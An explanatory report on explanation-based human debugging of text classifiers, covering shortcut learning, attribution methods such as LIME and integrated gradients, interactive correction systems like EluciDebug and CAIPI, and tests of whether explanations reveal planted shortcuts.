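# Explanation-Based Human Debugging of Text Classifiers

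## What it means to debug a text classifier through its explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or legitimate mail. Developers usually train it on examples that people have labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the classifier on labelled texts held back from training and count how many it gets right.

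Explanation-based human debugging repairs a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. A person inspects an explanation of what the model relies on and says what is wrong, and that feedback is used to change the model. The term comes from *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of natural language processing (NLP) research that defines it as fixing or mitigating bugs in a trained model using feedback people give in response to explanations of that model.

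### Bugs and shortcuts

In ordinary software, a bug is a mistake in the code. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. The survey uses the definition in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2020), which describes a bug as a contamination of the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model err or learn associations that cause errors. The contamination can be in the training data (such as wrong labels), the model (such as code that accidentally resets its parameters) or the test input (such as text of a kind absent from training). A model can therefore have a bug and still classify every test example correctly, because a bad association counts as a bug even before it causes an error.

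The most important bug here is the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In text classification, a shortcut is a pattern that correlates with a label in the training data and influences the model's predictions, even though it is not a reason for the label.

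A much-used example comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussion posts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The message-header word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same newsgroups, but 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects, with 819 pages in each class, where guessing would score 50%.

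The first figure is in-distribution, meaning the test text came from the same source as the training data, and the second is out-of-distribution, meaning the test text came from a different source. Only the second revealed the shortcut, because the held-out posts used for the first had the same headers as the training posts.

A model may ignore a suspicious correlation in the data, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the model uses a shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested ten such patterns in a collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They had a language model edit each text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, then measured whether the classifier's probability changed. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns,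 and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One pattern influenced neither model, even though it was strongly associated with its label (an odds ratio of about 10).

A model can learn a shortcut from very few examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name was associated with positive reviews and another with negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. The trained model, a version of GPT-2, correctly classified 84% of positive test reviews with their original actors' names, but 54% when those names were replaced with the one associated with negative reviews.

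### How an attribution comes about

An attribution is a score for each input word that says how much the word contributed to a prediction. One way to get such scores is to disturb the input and watch the output. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, makes many copies of a text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from which words remain. In symbols, it looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

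$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2,$$

where $z$ is one of the thinned-out copies, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words it kept, $f(z)$ is the classifier's output, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text $x$. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the list short enough to read. The weights are the attributions. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) works through a newsgroup post to which a classifier gave a 0.58 probability of atheism. "Posting" received a score of 0.15, meaning that without it the probability would fall to about 0.43.

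LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. With access, one can use the gradient instead: the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes slightly. A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up gradients along a straight path from an uninformative baseline $x'$, such as a blank text, to the actual input $x$:

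$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they account for the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline. They do not show how words interact, which the 2017 paper leaves as an open problem.

Both methods produce local explanations, which show why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a talk based on the survey, Lertvittayakumjorn (2021) distinguishes these from global explanations, which show how the model works as a whole. For the newsgroups, *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (2018) combined local scores from across the corpus into a single tree of influential words. "Posting", "Rutgers" and "com" were at the top of the tree, while "God" and "Christians" appeared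 only in the lower levels.

### A toy newsgroup classifier

Suppose a classifier adds up a score for each word in a post and labels the post "atheism" if the total is above zero and "Christianity" if it is below. "Posting" scores 2.0, "evidence" scores 0.8, "church" scores −1.5, and every other word scores zero.

Suppose a Christian writes a post that contains "posting", which scores 2.0, and "church", which scores −1.5. The total is 0.5, so the classifier wrongly labels the post as atheism. The explanation lists both words with their scores, and a reader who knows what a message header is can immediately see that "posting" comes from the header and isn't evidence of atheism. Without that word, the total is −1.5 and the classifier labels the post correctly.

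In a model this simple, the explanation is exact. Deleting a word changes the total by that word's score, and integrated gradients with an empty post as the baseline give the same number. This isn't guaranteed in a neural network, where the effect of one word can depend on all the others.

Now take an atheist's post with "posting" and "evidence". It scores 2.8 and the classifier files it correctly, but the explanation shows that 2.0 of the 2.8 points come from the header. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) discusses bugs of this type, which make a model right for the wrong reasons and which ordinary test scores miss.

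The toy case also shows how debugging differs from ordinary relabelling. Suppose the reader of the misfiled post reports only that the right answer is Christianity. Retraining could satisfy that correction by moving "church" from minus 1.5 to minus 2.1, which brings the total to minus 0.1. The post would then be classified correctly, but the shortcut would remain, so the next Christian post with "posting" but no "church" would score 2.0 and be labelled atheism. By correcting the explanation, the reader identifies which part of the sum was wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) compared the two kinds of feedback in a user study, using a classifier that sorted passages from computer science and history textbooks. Some participants gave no feedback, some gave feedback on the decision, and some could click on words to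 change which ones the system highlighted.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni do count a corrected label as debugging feedback if the person gave it in response to an explanation. For example, some methods explain a prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it most, and a person who finds a mislabelled example among them can correct its label.

The survey reserves "debugging" for work that both uncovers the causes of errors and fixes or mitigates them. Some researchers use the term for uncovering causes alone, but the survey leaves out studies that only reveal faults. *UNMASK* finds shortcuts and repairs the model, but it also falls outside the survey's scope because no person judges the explanation along the way.

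### Explanation, feedback, update

The survey describes debugging as a loop with three steps. The system presents explanations to a person, the person responds, and the developer or an automatic routine uses the response to update the model. The loop can run once or many times, as when Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers strike out words over three rounds. Repeating it lets people deal with major faults before minor ones, but corrections that each improve a single prediction can together make the model worse overall.

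The person giving feedback does not have to be the developer. A hospital's developers may have to ask doctors which words in a medical record matter, and an e-mail program can collect corrections from its users after release.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni sort the updates by what changes:

- **The parameters.** In the toy classifier, someone sets the score of "posting" to zero. This is quick and needs no retraining, but it works best where the explanation displays the parameters themselves, as in simple models that add up evidence word by word.
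- **The data.** The developer deletes "posting" from every training post, or adds posts in which the word appears under both labels, and trains again. Correcting wrong labels belongs here too. Since only the data changes, the approach works with any model.
- **The training.** The developer keeps the data and alters the procedure. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, write the most common version for highlighted words as $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CLS}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EXP}}$. The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the distance between the model's attributions and the ones a person considers right, and training with such a penalty is known as explanation regularization. Switching off features inside the network before retraining also counts as a change to the training.

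The survey covers 15 studies, the earliest from 2009. The candidates were a few well-known papers, papers linked to them by citation in either direction, and 234 others that appeared in more than one of 16 keyword searches. Eleven of the 15 studies changed the data, four changed the parameters and four changed the training, with some making two of these changes. Thirteen dealt with classifying single texts. Ten used only local explanations, two used only global ones, and three used both.

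This body of evidence is small and rather old. Four of the 15 studies involved no people and used simulated feedback, which is corrections from a program that has the right answers. Only two studies used pretrained language models such as BERT, and all 15 used English text. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found no study that compared the ways of updating a model to see which suits which task.

### The argument in five premises

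The case for the method is easy to state as a chain:

1. The explanation shows the shortcut.
2. The person recognises it as wrong.
3. The feedback can express what is wrong.
4. The update removes the reliance without moving it elsewhere.
5. The corrected model does better on new text.

In the toy example, the setup nearly guarantees the first four. In practice, each can fail separately, and a single accuracy figure at the end of the loop is not enough to identify which one failed.

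Accurate explanations may not help someone debug a classifier if that person never sees the ones that reveal the fault. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative sentence containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, so that the word became a sign of praise. BERT, trained on the remaining sentences, classified 47.5% of the test sentences containing "movie" correctly, no better than chance. The attributions made the fault easy to notice, but only in those sentences, which made up less than 3.3% of the data. Someone who reads ten explanations picked at random therefore has less than a 30% chance of seeing one that reveals the fault.

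Recognizing a faulty model from its explanations is also harder than it sounds. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds in photographs. One model relied on the background, and most participants noticed that the highlighting did not fall where they expected. Yet their median rating of its fitness for sale was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the attribution method, and some recommended it. People who saw the fault did not reliably act on it, though text may be easier or harder to judge than images.

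Striking out a word is enough feedback when the fault lies in a single word, such as "posting", but it helps little when the fault lies in a relation between words, as when a model decides that one sentence follows from another because the two share most of their vocabulary. Hartmann and Sonntag point out that highlighted words can convey only how important parts of the input are, not the background knowledge or causal reasoning that a task may require.

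Deleting a feature can shift the classifier's reliance to another one. Ribeiro and colleagues report that even without the headers, their newsgroup classifier relied on the names of prolific posters. In the toy version, suppose each header also contains "host", which had a score of zero while "posting" was available. After someone deletes "posting" and retrains the classifier, "host" may score 1.9. The Christian post then totals 0.4, and the classifier misfiles it as before.

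The other four premises can all hold without the classifier doing better on new text. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a version of their classifier on data from which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand. Its accuracy on the web pages rose from 57.3% to 69.0%, but its accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts fell from 94.0% to 88.6%, so a developer watching only the in-distribution score would have rejected the repair. Setting the score for "posting" to zero changes nothing on a page where the word never occurs, because the score never enters the sum. Any improvement on such a page has to come from retraining, when the classifier learns to separate the classes using the remaining words. If few of those words are relevant to religion outside the newsgroup, removing the misleading words leaves the classifier with less information and no better at its task.

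## Correcting a model word by word

After a reader strikes out "posting" in an explanation, the developer must still decide how to change the classifier. The developer can delete the word from the training texts and retrain, lower the word's weight, or add training examples in which the word varies but the label does not. These three changes have different effects, even in the toy newsgroup classifier.

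### Deleting, reweighting and adding examples

Deleting "posting" from the model is the bluntest correction. It fixes the classification of the Christian's post with "posting" and "church", and the atheist's post with "posting" and "evidence" still scores 0.8 and stays correct. But an atheist's post in which "posting" was the only scoring word now scores zero, and the classifier has no basis for a decision until retraining gives weight to another word in the post. That word may be sensible, or it may also come from the header, as "host" does.

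Reweighting keeps the word but makes it count for less, so the size of the change matters. If each complaint cuts the word's weight by 20%, the weight of "posting" falls from 2.0 to 1.6, the Christian's post totals 0.1, and the classifier still labels it atheism. The weight has to fall below 1.5, a cut of more than 25%, before the classifier labels that post Christianity. A Christian's post with "posting" and no "church" is mislabeled at any weight above zero. A system that makes small fixed cuts can accept a correct complaint without changing any labels, and the person can't tell whether they chose the wrong word or the cut was too small.

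Adding examples works less directly. A user could copy the atheist's post containing "posting" and "evidence", remove "posting" from the copy, and keep the atheism label. The copy scores 0.8, already on the correct side of zero, so a training procedure that reacts only to mistakes would not change any weights. Many procedures require more than a correct classification. A support vector machine finds the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares) that put every training post's score at least 1 from zero on the correct side. If the original post were the only training example, each of its two words would get a weight of 0.5. With the copy added, "evidence" must have a weight of 1.0 because it is the copy's only word. That weight is also enough for the original post, so the weight of "posting" drops to zero.

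In a real collection, some atheists' posts contain the header but not the word "evidence". Training on these posts keeps raising the weight of "posting" until counterexamples are added for them too.

### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, proposed a two-way exchange in which the program explains its decisions and the user explains where the reasoning went wrong. Their prototype, AutoCoder, helped with the social science task of labelling each segment of a transcript with one of four categories, such as "seeking information". It used a variant of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. Users could delete a reason the program gave, or highlight words and punctuation as reasons of their own, which the program added as new features with a high weight.

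In the main experiment, 74 people with no machine learning experience each worked with two of four versions of AutoCoder. All four versions showed the most influential features and accepted corrections. One version added information about the program's logic, such as how many segments a rule could affect. Another added information about the program's output, including a pie chart of its confidence in each label. The third had both, and the fourth had neither.

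Kulesza and colleagues compared a classifier that used only the participants' label changes with one that also used their explanations. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (what share of the items given a label should have it) with recall (what share of the items that should have the label get it). Explanations improved F1 significantly only in the version with output information, by 18% on average. Individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. In the other versions, explanations made no significant difference overall, and many individual changes made the classifier worse. The version with both additions included everything in the successful one, so the pie charts alone can't explain the success. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that too many displays confused people.

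Five years later, in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) set out design rules and built a second system around them. An explanation should not present the model as simpler than it is (soundness), leave out anything the model uses (completeness), or overwhelm the reader. These aims conflict when a model uses 10,000 words, because a complete explanation would be unreadable and a list of the top ten would be incomplete. They therefore shrank the model. The new system, EluciDebug, began with only the ten words that a statistical test picked as the most informative.

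Under the remaining rules, users should be able to correct the model directly on the explanation and undo the correction afterwards. The system should always act on the correction and show even small effects, so that users can tell whether they are making progress.

EluciDebug looked like an e-mail program that sorted messages into two folders. Each word the classifier used had a bar for each folder. Users could drag the bars up or down, remove words or add new ones. An undo button reversed any number of changes. Arrows marked every rise or fall in the classifier's confidence, and a grey background marked messages whose predicted folder had just changed.

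The bars controlled a specific term in the naive Bayes formula. The classifier estimates the probability of word $n$ in a message of class $c$ as

$$\Pr(w_n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}},$$

where $F_{nc}$ counts how often the word occurs in the training messages of that class, and the sums run over all the words. The term $p_{nc}$ is usually 1 and stops the estimate from falling to zero for a word that never occurred. EluciDebug let the user change it, which amounts to adding imaginary occurrences of the word. Suppose "stanley" occurs three times in the hockey messages and the user's adjustment sets $p$ to 6. If the count later grows to 30, six imaginary occurrences hardly matter. EluciDebug therefore recalculated $p$ to keep its ratio to the real count, which in this case gives 60.

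The toy classifier's scores fit this scheme if the classes are equally large and each score is the natural logarithm of a ratio of two such probabilities. A score of 2.0 then means that "posting" is about 7.4 times as likely in an atheist's post as in a Christian's. Cutting the score by 20% reduces that to about 5 times, which still outweighs "church", a word about 4.5 times as likely in a Christian's post.

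Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. The messages came from the hockey and baseball sections of 20 Newsgroups. The classifier started with five labelled messages per sport, and another 1,185 messages were unlabelled. Participants had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible. One group had the full system, while the control group could only label messages and saw no explanations.

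| Average result | Labelling only (37 people) | Explanations and word corrections (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | none | 61 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with every word from the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (maximum 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

With the short word list, word corrections worked better, raising F1 by an average of 0.34% per action against 0.16% for the control group, although the control group completed more actions in the half hour (about 182 against 108). The control group's classifier always used the ten words that the program picked, while the other group ended with about 36 on average. List length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since F1 did not improve in a separate test where the program itself chose up to 50 words.

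Kulesza and colleagues ran the comparison that used every word after the sessions, with only the labels that people had given, so the word corrections played no part in it. It compared 47 labels with 182, and the larger set produced the better classifier. Still, plain labelling with a full vocabulary gave the best average in the study, 0.94, compared with 0.85 when people corrected words. The case for explanatory debugging here is strongest when labels are scarce, and after the same number of actions the labelling group never had the better classifier.

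The people who received explanations also understood the classifier better, mainly because they recognised that it used words with no obvious link to either sport. Few people in either group realised that the number of messages in each folder also affected predictions. Understanding and final F1 were only weakly correlated (0.28).

All the messages came from one old collection, so the experiment can't show whether correcting words removes a shortcut that would fail on messages from other sources. Its participants mostly supplied knowledge that the model could not have learned from ten training messages.

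### Striking out words in a crowd

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2016 with the atheism and Christianity classifier that did far worse on web pages than on newsgroup posts. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, they hired workers who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. In each round, each worker saw ten posts, in which LIME had highlighted up to ten words each, and marked the words the classifier should stop using. The workers did not know the web pages existed.

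In the first round, ten people deleted words, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five people then inspected each of those, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round of the same kind gave 250. Retraining between rounds matters because the classifier can start relying on a substitute for a deleted word. In the toy classifier, "host" gains weight only after "posting" is deleted, so readers have no chance to delete it until the second round.

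The choice of posts also mattered. Some workers saw posts picked at random. Others saw posts picked by an algorithm, which first rated each word by its importance in explanations across the collection. It then added posts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation added new words with the highest total rating. Workers who saw these posts removed 200 words on average over the three rounds, compared with 157 for random posts, and their classifiers did better on the web pages.

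Average accuracy on the web pages rose from 57.3%, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni say it improved after every round. Ribeiro and colleagues plot the gain for each round but do not state a final figure in their text. The closest comparison is the 69.0% reached by the version they had cleaned by hand. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so a finished classifier required just under 11 minutes of inspection.

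This is better evidence than a higher score on held-out posts, because nobody could have tuned the deletions to the web pages. The workers also agreed a good deal. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. The experiment lacks a group that deleted words without seeing explanations, for example from a list of the most frequent ones, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from LIME and how much from asking people which words have to do with religion.

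### CAIPI and its counterexamples

Deleting a word from the training data requires a model whose inputs are words. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, wanted a method for any classifier and any local explanation. Their method, CAIPI, builds on active learning, in which the program chooses the examples for a person to label. After training on a small labelled set, it repeats these steps:

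1. The program selects an unlabelled example, typically one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts a label, and LIME lists the words that contributed most.
3. A person checks both. If the label is wrong, the person supplies the correct one. If the label is right and the explanation is wrong, the person marks the words that should not have counted.
4. For each marked word, the program makes a fixed number of copies of the text. It keeps the label and changes that word, either at random or to another value.
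5. The program adds the example and its copies to the training set, retrains, and goes back to the first step until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

For the atheist's post with "posting" and "evidence", the person confirms the label and marks "posting", and the program creates copies in which "posting" is missing or replaced. Teso and Kersting show why this should work in a support vector machine that adds up weighted features. If two copies $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ both lie exactly at the required distance from the boundary, they have the same score, so

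$$\langle w, \phi(\bar{x}_1) - \phi(\bar{x}_2) \rangle = 0,$$

where $w$ holds the weights and $\phi$ turns a text into numbers. The copies differ only in the marked word, so the equation pushes the weight of that word towards zero. Copies that lie further from the boundary than required have no such effect.

The toy classifier also shows a weakness in the third step. The Christian's post with "posting" and "church" scores 0.5, close to the boundary, while the atheist's post scores 2.8, so a program that selects uncertain cases will pick the Christian's post. The predicted label is wrong, so CAIPI asks for the correct one and does not require the person to act on the explanation. As with ordinary relabelling, retraining may then leave the weight on "posting" unchanged. The atheist's post would have prompted the right correction, but the program is less likely to select it because the shortcut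 makes its score so high.

Bad explanations are another problem, especially early on. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, a longer version of the work, Teso and Kersting (2018) warn that a model with little training can produce arbitrarily poor explanations, which may draw the person's attention to irrelevant words. They suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds.

Teso and Kersting measured CAIPI's effect on models using simulated user feedback that caught every wrongly highlighted item and never made a mistake. In the text experiment, logistic regression (another classifier that adds up weighted words) separated atheist from Christian posts in 20 Newsgroups. They had already removed the headers and footers, and "posting" with them. A statistical procedure selected about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated user objected whenever LIME highlighted any of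 the others. They generated the counterexamples with an older technique for learning from words that people mark as reasons.

The 2019 paper reports that, for text, the classifier's explanations matched the list of relevant words better with corrections than without. It leaves accuracy to the longer version. The better match is a weaker result than it may seem, because the statistical procedure chose the words and no person judged whether they had anything to do with religion. The list could therefore have included the name of someone who posted often.

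The large gain in accuracy that Teso and Kersting report comes from an experiment on pictures of clothes. They added a small patch to a corner of every image. Its shade depended on the label in the training images and was random in the test images. A neural network scored 48.2% on the test images without corrections, 82.1% with one counterexample per training image and 85.8% with five. Its accuracy on the training images fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, as one would expect once the patch stopped helping. Counterexamples can therefore remove a shortcut when someone supplies perfect ones for every training image, but a person could not correct nearly that many images by hand.

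Another test in the same paper shows that the learner also matters. Teso and Kersting built small coloured images in which two rules either both held or both failed, so labels alone could not show which rule was meant. Counterexamples pointing to one rule clearly steered a support vector machine that favours a few features. They had little effect on a version that spreads weight over many features, which could satisfy the corrections and still use both rules.

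*Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Slany, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, generalises the CAIPI algorithm. But the text experiments described here all date from 2010 to 2019, and none corrected a neural network.

### When the same word is a shortcut and evidence

All three updates respond to the complaint that a word should not matter, but some words should matter in one text and not in another. Ribeiro and colleagues list "host" among the header words that have no connection to either class. In a post about communion, though, "host" means the consecrated bread and is good evidence that the post is about Christianity.

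A classifier with a single weight for "host" can't treat the word differently from one post to another. The word should count for nothing in an atheist's post that has it in the header, but towards Christianity in a Christian's post about communion. If "host" is the only scoring word in both posts, deleting it removes the only evidence in the communion post. A negative weight keeps that evidence but pushes every post with the header towards Christianity.

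Counterexamples don't help this kind of classifier either. If a developer copies a post and removes "host" from the header but not the body, a model that records only which words occur gets the same input from both versions. LIME has the same limitation when it treats a text as a set of words. It gives "host" one score however many times the word appears, so the person looking at the explanation can't say which occurrence is the problem.

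Some cases that look similar are easier. Kulesza and colleagues describe an engineer who wants e-mails from her colleague Bob in their own folder, unless they mention hockey, in which case they belong with the office sports pool. Ordinary weights can handle this if "hockey" outweighs "Bob", because the name means the same thing in every message and only its priority changes.

For "host", the developer has to give the classifier a finer distinction, for instance by treating the word in a header and the word in the body as separate features. AutoCoder's users could do something similar by building a feature from several words, or from words in neighbouring segments. People seem to want that freedom. Before building AutoCoder, Kulesza and colleagues asked nine students to correct labelled transcripts on paper and explain their reasons, and the students talked about combinations of words more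 than single words. One pointed to "why does" as a sign that the speaker was seeking information. But in the later experiment, explanations helped in only one version out of four, which suggests that letting people write richer rules is not enough to make the rules good.

A model that takes word order and context into account could in principle learn the distinction from counterexamples. The developer would make copies in which "host" varies in the header but stays unchanged in the sermon, all with the same label. Deletion can't make this distinction, even with a more capable model. In the crowd experiment, a worker judged a word from its use in a few posts, and retraining then removed it from every post.

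## Whether an explanation shows the shortcut at all

Every correction described so far starts with someone noticing a suspicious word in an explanation. This requires the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on. The shortcut also has to occur in the texts whose explanations the person reads, and the person has to recognise it as a fault. In the toy newsgroup classifier, the attributions are exact and "posting" is plainly header text, so only the second condition could fail, if the person read posts that didn't contain the word. With a neural network, any of the three can fail.

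### Planting a shortcut to test attributions

Nobody can mark an attribution right or wrong without knowing what the model relied on, and for a neural network this is usually unknown. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, got around the problem by planting the shortcuts themselves:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that gives away the label.
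2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert invented words that occur nowhere else in it, and set each copy's label according to the inserted words. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new texts whose labels depend only on the inserted words. The first model should score close to 100% and the second about 50%, which confirms that the first model uses the shortcut and that nothing else in the texts gives the label away.
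5. Check how high each attribution method ranks the inserted words.

The planted shortcuts were of three types. In the simplest, one word determines the label. In another, a word determines the label only if a second word is also present. In the third, both words occur under both labels and only their order matters. The two-word versions imitate a fault other researchers had found in film review classifiers, which relied on phrases such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing without the other words.

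If the shortcut has $k$ words, the score for a method is the average share of them among its $k$ highest-ranked words:

$$P = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}_k(x)|}{k},$$

where $D$ is the set of test texts. The table gives this score for sentences from film reviews, which average 20 words, so a random guess would find a single planted word about one time in 20. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text one word at a time.

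| Attribution method | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

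The best method for an LSTM can be among the worst for BERT. Gradient times input finds a single-word shortcut every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT. A method that finds a simple shortcut may also miss part of a harder one. The length of the gradient finds 95% of single-word shortcuts in the LSTM but only about half the words of an ordered pair, so a reader may see the "3" without the "out of 10".

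Small choices in the calculation matter as much as the choice of method. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list and has to be reduced to one score. For BERT, using the list's length as a vector (the L2 norm) works very well, but using the mean of its entries works badly, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. In a set of Wikipedia comments, a reader checking words in order of their mean scores would have had to go through about 48 on average to reach the single planted word, which the L2 norm ranked first. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another study from about the same time, which used means, found only 12–13% of single-word shortcuts.

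Because the length is never negative, it would highlight both "posting" and "church" in the Christian's post without showing that they move the prediction toward opposite labels. The figures come from a single training run of each model, and the planted shortcuts were perfectly reliable, which real ones seldom are. Bastings and colleagues caution that the results may differ for models of another size or design.

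A method can also pass this test and be of little use to a developer. The planted words were invented symbols, which anyone could spot in the raw text without an explanation. Idahl and colleagues therefore want planted shortcuts to look natural. They criticise an earlier dataset in which researchers inserted the words "text" and "video" into sentences at random, because the broken grammar reveals the shortcut. They propose a shared collection of models with verified bugs, on which researchers would compare explanations by how well and how quickly people find the bugs with them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) frames debugging as a decision problem. The developer sees texts, predictions and explanations, chooses a repaired model, and is judged by that model's accuracy on new texts. The value of an explanation is the accuracy it adds beyond what the developer could achieve with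 the texts and predictions alone.

### The chance of seeing the right text

Idahl and colleagues describe a planted shortcut by its coverage, the share of texts that contain it, and its productivity, the share of those texts that have the most common label among them. "Posting" had a coverage of 0.22 and a productivity of 0.99 in the newsgroup training posts. Their own shortcut, "movie", had a productivity of 1 and a coverage below 0.033.

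Coverage determines how likely a reader is to come across the shortcut. If it occurs in a share $p$ of the texts and the reader sees $n$ texts picked at random, the chance that at least one contains it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a shortcut appears in 1% of texts and a reader looks at ten, the chance that at least one contains it is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. The table applies the formula to shortcuts from earlier in the report, using the upper limit for "movie".

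| Shortcut | Share of texts | Chance that ten random texts include it | Texts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Posting" in newsgroup posts | 22% | 92% | 13 |
| "Movie" in film review sentences | 3.3% | 29% | 90 |
| A shortcut in one text in a hundred | 1% | 10% | 299 |
| Planted actors' names in film reviews | 0.3% | 3% | 998 |

GPT-2 relied on the actors' names enough to misclassify reviews, so a model can learn a shortcut that a person reading randomly chosen explanations would almost certainly miss.

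These figures are also optimistic. A reader might dismiss one odd word in one explanation as noise and want to see it twice before suspecting a pattern. If the shortcut covers 1% of texts, the chance of seeing it at least twice in ten texts is 0.4%. Attributions can also miss the word when it is present. With a better baseline than the one in the earlier table, integrated gradients ranked the single planted word first in 71% of sentences for BERT. At that rate, the chance that ten random explanations show a 1% shortcut at the top falls from 10% to about 7%.

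Choosing which texts to explain can improve the odds that a reader sees the shortcut. The algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues used avoids showing the reader many explanations that highlight the same word, such as "posting", but it covers words that appear in many explanations before those that appear in few.

Another option is to explain only the model's mistakes, as two of the studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey did. This works poorly for a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. If held-out newsgroup posts had the same proportions as the training posts, 22% would contain "posting" and 1% of those would be Christian, or 0.22% of all posts. The classifier got 6% of held-out posts wrong, so "posting" could have caused at most about 4% of its mistakes. Ten random mistakes would have at most about a 31% chance of including one caused by "posting", compared with a 92% chance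 that ten random posts include the word.

Idahl and colleagues suggest grouping similar explanations and summarising each group. If a shortcut affects 1% of 10,000 texts, the 100 affected explanations might form their own group, even though a random sample would probably miss them all. The survey also recommends explaining groups of predictions, such as all the texts wrongly assigned to one class, though in 2021 it found no debugging study that had tried this. Other approaches don't require reading individual texts. They include word clouds that summarise what a network's internal features respond to, and statistical searches for words that appear suspiciously often with one label.

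### Shortcuts nobody suspects

A developer who already suspects that the word "posting" is a shortcut can look up posts that contain it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines how much explanations help someone with no such suspicion. All the models in the study classified images, so the results apply to text only by analogy.

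They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and marked one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the mark to images that a model had assigned to other classes. If the model switched more than 85% of these images to the marked class, they counted it as relying on the mark. Models that they counted as normal switched less than 10% of the images.

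When a hand X-ray contained the tag, attribution maps from the faulty model highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map highlighting only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But maps from a normal model, which didn't use the tag, had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal map. A developer who sees the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

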